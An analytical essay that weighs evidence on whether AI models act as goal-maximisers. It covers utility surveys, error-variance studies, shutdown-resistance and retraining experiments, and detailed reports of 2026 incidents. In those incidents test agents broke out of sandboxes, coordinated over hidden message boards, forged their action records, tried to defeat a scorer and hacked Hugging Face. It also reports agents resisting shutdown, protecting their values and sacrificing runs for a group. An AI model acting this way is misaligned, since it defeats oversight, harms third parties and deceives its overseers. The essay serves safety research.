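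Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers treated each outcome's utility as a random quantity with an average $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. A model then picks outcome $x$ over outcome $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The subscripts show which outcome each number belongs to, and the function $\Phi$ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and each has a variance of 1, the model should pick the one with the higher average about 76% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best matched each model's answers. A close match means one utility function summarises the answers well.

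The match improved as models became larger, and their preferences became more decisive and formed fewer cycles. Coin-flip answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Larger models also tended to value situations that were likely to lead to good outcomes, and this effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

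A maximiser has much more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. Someone who cares about friends, money and honesty can have perfectly transitive preferences and no wish to take over the world. The danger depends on which outcomes rank highest and whether the system acts to bring them about. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but that larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that gave AI coercive power.

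The answer format may also make a model's preferences look more complete than they are. A model that cannot compare two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B", and decisive answers count as evidence of complete preferences. Elliott Thornley's example of the egg and the wedding album suggests a better test, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether a model that was evenly split now favours it. If it doesn't, the model has a preferential gap.

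### Whether the preferences govern action

Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, meaning what a model says it would choose. They tried once to go further by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, but the answers were still only what the model said it would do. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

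*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether such preferences affect how well models work. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the survey with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges compared the pieces without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

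Pieces written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, no better than chance. A promise to save 1,000 lives did not improve the work either. The models were capable of better work, since their pieces won 76.8% of the time when the researchers told them how important a good performance was.

This is strong evidence that a ranking from a survey need not work as an incentive, but weaker evidence that models have no goals. A model trained to do good work on every request has little reason to do better for a prize, and it may not believe that the sponsor exists. The content of the promise did matter when winning would fund something harmful. The models' work then got worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons against work written with no promise. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but did not reliably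 predict their performance on tasks.

Other work suggests that the results depend heavily on the test. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that models' stated preferences, like people's, often diverge from their behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain results describe later actions substantially better than stated preferences do. So a utility function might describe a model's actions even if it differs from the one a survey recovers.

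Consistency also depends on the kind of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgments about what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If a model values one flight at $300 and another at $250, it should also judge that $50 would make up for swapping the first for the second. The models' answers were far from consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. These were judgments on someone else's behalf, so they do not refute the finding about the models' own preferences, but they do show that a model can choose coherently between two sentences and still give incoherent numerical judgments.

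### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A maximiser with the wrong goal would keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in this way by splitting their errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far a model's average answer is from the target, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. For squared errors,

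$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and researchers ask four models the question four times each.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
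| C | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| D | 10, 11, 10, 11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |

Models A and B have the same total error, but A's errors are consistent while B's vary. The difference matters most over many steps. An agent that drifts by 0.1 in the same direction at each of 100 steps ends up 10 away from where it should be. If the direction is random each time, it typically ends up about 1 away, because most of the errors cancel.

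Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice tests, programming tasks and a questionnaire about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

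The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models did better overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

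Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected from statistics. Hägele and colleagues doubt that this would help much in the real world, where an agent often cannot undo an action and try again. But an agent could still compare several plans before acting, so the limit applies more to execution than to planning.

### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The study's summary suggests that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that this conclusion confuses a technical measure with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". Models C and D in the table show the problem. Model D has a tenth of C's error and a quarter of its bias, and nobody would call it the less coherent model in everyday speech,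 but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high.

The researchers accept part of this criticism. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of them suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agrees that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defends the approach because he thinks measured trends in the types of error predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He argues that if a model's remaining errors are mostly variance, any unintended goals it pursues will probably differ between runs.

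*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that the finding about reasoning length could be a property of the questions, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, answers would vary more after longer reasoning, whichever model produced them. The correlation would still be real, but it would be less informative about how capable models fail.

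Hägele and colleagues themselves raise the limit that matters most for the maximiser model. Their tasks had clear targets, and they do not think the models' training had rewarded anything very different. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will get closer to that wrong target, and the resulting bias will remain while other errors shrink. The measure would also miss a system like Alex in Ajeya Cotra's scenario, whose few errors on the tests would reveal nothing about its goal.

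Mazeika and colleagues averaged a model's answers to short questions and checked whether the averages formed a consistent ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much individual attempts varied. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model could rank the same 500 outcomes in the same order every month and still fail a long programming task differently each time.

The findings have different implications for the maximiser. If the rankings come to guide action, more capable systems should increasingly work towards the same ends in every situation. If long tasks continue to produce scattered errors, a single system's long plan to take over should tend to fail at some unpredictable point. A rogue population would suffer less from these errors, because it could succeed even if some of its agents failed.

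### Shutdown tests and their controls

Resistance to shutdown is the best-known prediction of instrumental convergence, and Palisade has tested 13 models for it in an experiment described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). The models were solving a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

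A survival drive could explain the resistance, but so could an attempt to finish the maths. To separate these explanations, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* uses a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that led to shutdown, so even an attempt to hand in its answers early counted as a failure.

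| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| An earlier instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same statement, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two conditions are the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it faced being wiped and replaced, and finishing the maths should not have made it more willing to stop. Under the clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small independent replication in which o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 under the clarified ones.

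Palisade found that its clarified instructions did not remove all resistance, and the same wording worked less well in Google DeepMind's version of the test. The researchers conclude that behaviour is very sensitive to wording and that the test is too noisy to rule out a mild preference for survival.

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a critic argues that this explanation misses the worrying part of the result. The model worked out that being switched off would prevent it from finishing, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning this time, the critic says, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful act that might help with some task. One of the researchers replies that the result supports only a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because of the task in front of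 it, and does not show that training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself.

The maximiser threat model doesn't need a survival drive, since the paperclip factory agent resisted without any wish to survive. It does need a goal that stays in force after the user says to stop, and the models tested mostly gave up the maths when the order was clear.

### Newer models and verified orders

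*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test, covers a wider range of work. It inserted an order to stop at various points in records of agents doing programming and other computer tasks, then gave each record to a model to continue. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a total of 63,000 times. A model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its operator.

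The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Four of the seven models stayed at or below 1.1% in every setting. These results don't show resistance rising steadily with ability, though the models differ in training as well as ability.

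Non-compliance in this study usually meant carrying on with the task, which is much milder than interfering with a shutdown mechanism. It was not always due to doubt about the order. In the developer sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. The models' stated reasons included putting the task first and being nearly finished. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed the order and then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its finished work. Biyani and colleagues note that stated reasons do not establish a model's underlying motivation.

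Removing the signature check raised non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2 from 11.7% to 47.5% for the Qwen model and from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5. But these two models were also the least likely to obey fake stop orders hidden in the files they were reading. Claude Fable 5 obeyed one of 32 and the Qwen model obeyed none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. A model that ignores an unverified order may therefore be guarding against trickery, which would be wrongly scored as a failure in a test that counts only refusals to stop.

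### Goals that outlast a task

An assigned task gives a model a reason to keep running until it finishes the task or the user cancels it. A lasting goal of the model's own would persist across conversations and tasks, even after a clear order to stop. The shutdown experiments have found little evidence of such goals.

Experiments on retraining give better evidence of a lasting goal than an unfinished maths problem does, because no user had assigned the model the values that retraining would change. When Ryan Greenblatt and others led Claude 3 Opus to expect retraining, it often tried to take its own weights. *Against Coercion* (2026) quotes private reasoning in which the model decided not to answer honestly because of "the risk of my values/goals being altered". The essay concludes that language models already have a functional value of self-preservation. That goes too far, because the model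 was apparently protecting its values, and continued existence would matter to it only as a means of doing so.

In a survey of models, Mazeika and colleagues asked them to rank futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models ranked these futures lower, especially when the reversal affected a strong preference. This matches Bostrom's argument that a system will judge a change of goals by its present goals. However, the researchers say the result does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

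*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes earlier questionnaires in which larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals. It adds that a model's choice to keep running does not prove that it is motivated by self-preservation. Imitation could also explain the choice. A University of California study, reported by Fortune (2026), found that models sometimes act to keep other models running. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying how humans protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If models often protected each other, this would matter more to the rogue population threat model than to the single maximiser one, because it would give separate agents a reason to cooperate.

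Training can produce a lasting disposition. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to argue for their own continued operation. The behaviour carried over to 36 new scenarios, including replacement and deactivation, and was strongest when the training examples gave explicit first-person reasons. A model can therefore acquire such a disposition without a task that requires it, though this result does not establish how often ordinary training has the same effect.

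Instability in models is evidence against the view that they behave like maximisers. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reviews work in which preferences become more consistent as models grow, but also work in which a model's persona drifts during long conversations and tasks. A maximiser whose goals drifted during a long plan might abandon it partway through. Developers have commercial reasons to reduce this drift, so it may not last.

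### From present models to a superintelligence

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation and for strategic deception as "weakly plausible", which is a judgement of the evidence's quality, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. The reviewers add that weak evidence about current models sets no limit on what more capable ones might do.

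Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he objects to inferring that they would resist even when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. No model in Palisade's experiment was causing significant harm, and a system that also cares about human welfare would have a strong reason to stop if it were causing such harm. This is a good objection to treating the experiments as proof, but it assumes that the system's concern for people would outweigh its other goals.

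Good behaviour is hard to interpret too. A weak maximiser, like the factory agent, would cooperate while resistance was unlikely to work, and models may also recognise that they are being tested. In 33% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply in Google DeepMind's original condition, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Suppose a model with a hidden goal recognises 99% of tests and resists in the other 1%. The chance that it never resists in 1,000 independent tests is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. But 1,000 runs of one scenario are not independent, since a model that recognises the scenario once will probably recognise it nearly every time. Varied and realistic tests are therefore more informative than many repetitions of one test. Biyani and colleagues built tests from developers' sessions, which AI judges found harder to recognise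 as tests than those built from benchmarks.

The most direct test would be to give a highly capable system a real opportunity to take control and observe whether it takes the opportunity. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers cannot run such experiments for the most dangerous abilities, so some of the missing evidence may never be available in advance.

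## What agents did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another. Without instructions from anyone at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research (another AI safety organisation), spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI also published a technical report. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its side in a timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s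 Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

### Impossible tasks and a message board

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. It gives an agent a piece of software with one known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. The instructions warned that any other method would fail. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag.

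OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks on 7 July, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its usual safeguards turned off.

Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. All of them could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and some noticed traces of other agents using it. Late on 8 July, an agent that came to call itself PHASEONE10841 realised that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folders' names. It asked for help in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way, and by the end of 13 July the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

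OpenAI traced a similar, earlier message board to 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were using what they had learned from them to reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages were.

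The agents launched in July couldn't read the erased notes, but OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when the earlier board was active. If agents that used the board completed more of their training tasks, training would have rewarded them for looking for such a channel. This explanation is plausible, but the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

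### A shared aim built on a mistake

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could probably have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the records of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version had no such check. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their records.

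Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. A thousand agents were no better than one at spotting this mistake because they were nearly all copies of one model, had access to the same paper, and read each other's messages.

Holden Karnofsky's argument about several hundred million copies did not explain why AI systems would act together. The July agents had different tasks, but a general method of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them, and one agent passing did not stop another from passing. They also often wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", even when doing so did not help with their own task. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain some of this.

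About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It organised work on three approaches: replacing the software under attack with an easier version, falsifying the records, and interfering with the grading. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents often passed parts of their assignments to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from the coordinator.

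The agents also developed rules for sharing the work, including holds, vetoes and named owners for shared files. In one case, an owner stopped responding and a file it owned disappeared. Another agent had a backup, but it announced a countdown and waited for objections before uploading it. The owner later returned and thanked that agent. The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before taking a risky action.

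Useful habits spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. A few hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, created one that attracted replies, and others copied the idea. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys that let others verify who had written a message, and they signed 429 messages. Imitation changes behaviour faster than natural selection among copied agents, because a new habit can spread without any agent reproducing or failing.

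Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. The group learned part of the command that ran the scorer, and it built a tool that made an agent's records show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained false entries made this way, though the ones the investigators found were small tests. But by 13 July, the agents hadn't managed to swap in an easier target or, as far as the investigators could see, erase their earlier cheating from the records.

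### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its task. For example, an agent could shut down the software it was supposed to attack to see whether a modified version would load in its place. If none did, the agent would almost certainly fail. In another experiment, agents left behind small programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers. The agents would no longer be running when the reports came in, and a fault in the program could make them fail.

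The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose because it was already poisoned, and that the experiment would save hundreds of others. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead. Another agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it judged its own chance of success to be close to zero, even though it still had a very large budget.

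An agent needs very little concern for others to make this choice if it expects to fail anyway. Suppose it has a 3% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.03 expected passes and the others gain 2. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass more than 1.5% as much as its own. If it had an 80% chance of passing, the threshold would be 40%.

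Most of the clearest examples involve agents that thought they were poisoned, so these cases are evidence of a willingness to help but only weak evidence of great selflessness. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs removed its own program minutes before submitting. It had judged that a riskier version might help in fewer than 5% of cases and could have a more than 20% chance of spoiling its task.

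These agents did not treat their own survival as an overriding goal. That fits the shutdown experiments, in which most resistance disappeared when the instructions were clear. Such agents are no easier to control, however, because defenders can't deter an agent by threatening to switch it off if it is willing to stop running for the group's sake.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful and asked on the board whether anyone had login details. The next day, another agent found working ones that their owners had left exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal data, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to help. By the afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 was running its own commands on the servers.

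More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack. They divided it into "lanes", with JAN183411 and a few others assigning the work. OpenAI found that in under 13 hours the agents went from controlling one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access to several computer clusters. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

Hugging Face's first analysis, which Zvi quotes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, suggested that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping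 their peers or the group. An AI model assigned these overlapping categories, and the investigators didn't have time to check them in detail.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hijacked account, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

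The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to. This weakens the hope that loyal AI systems would catch rogue ones. The agents had no obvious way to report the attack, and some wrote that reporting wasn't their job, so training and a reporting channel might have helped. But most agents that recognised the attack as improper joined it anyway, and some raised concerns on the message board instead of looking for a human.

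### How it ended, and what the agents left behind

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some external process ended their runs, but they couldn't identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One posted that its access no longer worked, and others waited for the service to recover.

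Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but that the company did not yet know which model the system used. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

By then, other agents had used keys and code that the earlier ones had left in Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found these files and used them to regain administrator access, and from there gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud computing environment. Anyone on the network could read the files, so the later agents didn't have to repeat the earlier agents' discoveries or inherit their weights.

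In the 2026 incidents, each agent's task ended with its run, but some agents passed on notes, tools and unfinished plans before they stopped. Agents can therefore pursue an aim for longer than any one of them runs. Researchers testing whether models have goals that outlast a task had looked for such goals in a single model.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 areas of Artifactory used for messages. By 25 July, the company had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it later moved the affected weights to restricted storage. OpenAI could shut the model down because the agents ran on its hardware.

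### What the investigators could and couldn't check

The basic facts of the attack are well supported. Both companies found the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face's records pointed to OpenAI's copy of Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The agents' intentions are less certain.

The three investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were, or describe their deception too charitably. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule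 out that it misled them. The transcripts themselves may also be unreliable, because one of the agents' projects was to falsify them.

The investigation's agreed scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from after 7 July. The scope left out the message board in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had no access to the research model that most of the agents used.

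OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

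### Breaking out, breaking in and full escape

Reports that an agent "escaped" can refer to three different events. An agent breaks out when it gets past the limits of its sandbox, and breaks in when it gains access to somebody else's system. It has fully escaped only when it can keep running after its developer tries to shut it down, usually because its weights are on hardware the developer doesn't control.

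The July agents broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face, but there is no evidence that they fully escaped. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* makes a similar distinction, saying that a model able to leave its sandbox could eventually steal weights.

Hugging Face's timeline of the attack, as quoted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 machines, which would have survived attempts to delete its parts one by one. This fell short of full escape. OpenAI's report describes control programs that fetched the agents' commands, ran them and returned the results. Such a program can keep a break-in going, but it can't generate new plans once the model behind it stops.

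The agents that reached OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came closer. Patel thinks that, on the public evidence, agents could have set up a lasting hidden presence inside OpenAI or copied their weights out, though he doubts they did. An OpenAI researcher known as Roon replied that the machines the agents took over were separate from the clusters with access to weights. Patel accepts the correction but points out that nobody independent has investigated that part of the incident.

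### Where the incident fits between the two models

| Feature | Rogue population | Single maximiser | July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Many | One | About 1,200 |
| Source of new members | Agents copy themselves | It may copy itself | OpenAI launched more agents, and some found the board |
| Aim | No common goal required | One goal, pursued without limit | Passing a test and helping other agents to pass |
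| Computing power | Rented or hijacked | Whatever it can take | Mostly supplied by OpenAI |
| Target of concealment | Defenders looking for copies | People who could correct it | Mainly an imagined automated scorer |
| How people could stop it | Disable every copy | They couldn't, once it was dominant | End the runs and cancel the credentials |

In number and ability, the July agents resemble a rogue population. None of them had anything like a decisive lead over people, and they achieved most by dividing up the work. They were more coordinated than the population model requires, which made them more dangerous than the same number of agents working separately. But they didn't earn money or pay for their main computing power, and the group grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI had launched, so it had no new recruits once OpenAI stopped launching them.

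The single-maximiser model explains a different part of what happened. Passing a hacking test is a small, temporary aim, yet agents pursuing it collected credentials, gained administrator rights and tried to increase what the whole group could do, as instrumental convergence predicts. The incident also suggests that a limited goal may not restrain an agent that thinks the permitted route is closed. But the agents weren't trying to maximise anything, and many seem to have joined the attack in the vague hope of finding something useful.

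The agents also concealed much less than Alex, the model in Cotra's scenario. They often described their cheating openly in their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were trying to avoid detection by people, though they often tried to get round automated security checks. A hidden maximiser would presumably have been more careful, but the investigation would have been less likely to find it.

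### Cryptomining and a government test

Unlike the July agents, an agent in an earlier incident may have earned an income. A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba noticed a burst of security violations from its training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary break-in, then traced them to an agent it was training. The agent had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The team, whose report is quoted in PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026), said nobody had prompted the agent to do either.

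Cryptocurrency mining is an obvious source of income for a rogue agent, since it needs no customers and no identity check. But this agent was using hardware that its developers were paying for. Suspicious traffic is evidence that an agent diverted computing power, but it doesn't show that the agent could collect the proceeds and rent a machine with them. Mining is also conspicuous, and in this case it helped expose the agent.

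In August, the UK's AI Security Institute said that some of the agents it was testing had engaged in sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. According to Fortune (2026), agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Fake profiles could help a rogue population open accounts, and wiping evidence could help it survive removal. Neither involves self-replication, so the case doesn't contradict the institute's earlier finding that models hadn't spontaneously tried to copy themselves.

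### Warning, civilisation or negligence

In a passage that Patel quotes, Cotra writes that the July attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the *reward hacks* known six months earlier, in which agents got high scores by means that their developers didn't intend. She adds that she isn't sure there will be another warning before it is too late.

The route that worries her begins inside an AI company. Agents there run a hidden operation, disable the systems meant to detect it, and bring in newer models as the company develops them. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the agents control the company. This combines the two threat models, because the agents start as many cooperating copies and end up with the kind of power that the single-maximiser model gives to one system. They also never need to earn money, since the company pays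 for their hardware.

The incident supports parts of this account, including the cooperation and a newer model's use of earlier agents' work. It gives much less support to the idea that agents would work for months towards control of a company. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and many would have had no further use for Hugging Face once they passed. "Halfway" is also a judgement about how alarming the behaviour was, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover.

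Patel tells the story as the rise and fall of three "civilizations": the agents of May to early July, those that attacked Hugging Face, and those that later broke into OpenAI's systems. When readers objected that this made programs sound like people, he replied that the agents' behaviour makes no sense without words such as "intention" and "collaboration". Those words seem fair for the message board, where agents made plans together and kept agreements. "Civilization" is more misleading because it suggests a group that can support itself, and these groups got their members, computing power and electricity from OpenAI.

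Patel's version is most useful for emphasising inheritance, which worked differently each time. The second group couldn't read the first group's messages, so anything it inherited probably came through training. The third group could read files the second had left. Wiping the message board may interrupt inheritance through files, but it doesn't remove any habits that training has already put into the weights.

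Other experts object to calling the agents rogue. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents did exactly what they had learned to do in training. He says they communicated because training had rewarded communication, and he adds that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

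The record supports both. OpenAI trained the model for persistence and collaboration, gave it impossible tasks and reduced its safeguards. Staff found the message board in June and let the test continue. Better isolation and a quicker response might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

But Misra's explanation doesn't make the behaviour harmless. The agents' instructions were to use one particular flaw, and many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Training had apparently given them a tendency that conflicted with their instructions, as also happens in goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions misaligned with the agents' assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

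Either threat model could also realistically start with negligence. The first members of a rogue population don't need to defeat perfect security if somebody leaves a way out. Guerrero-Saade's reading does lower the estimate of the agents' ability, because breaking out of a badly guarded sandbox is weaker evidence of dangerous skill than breaking out of a well-guarded one. But the agents also found and used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so carelessness wasn't the whole explanation.

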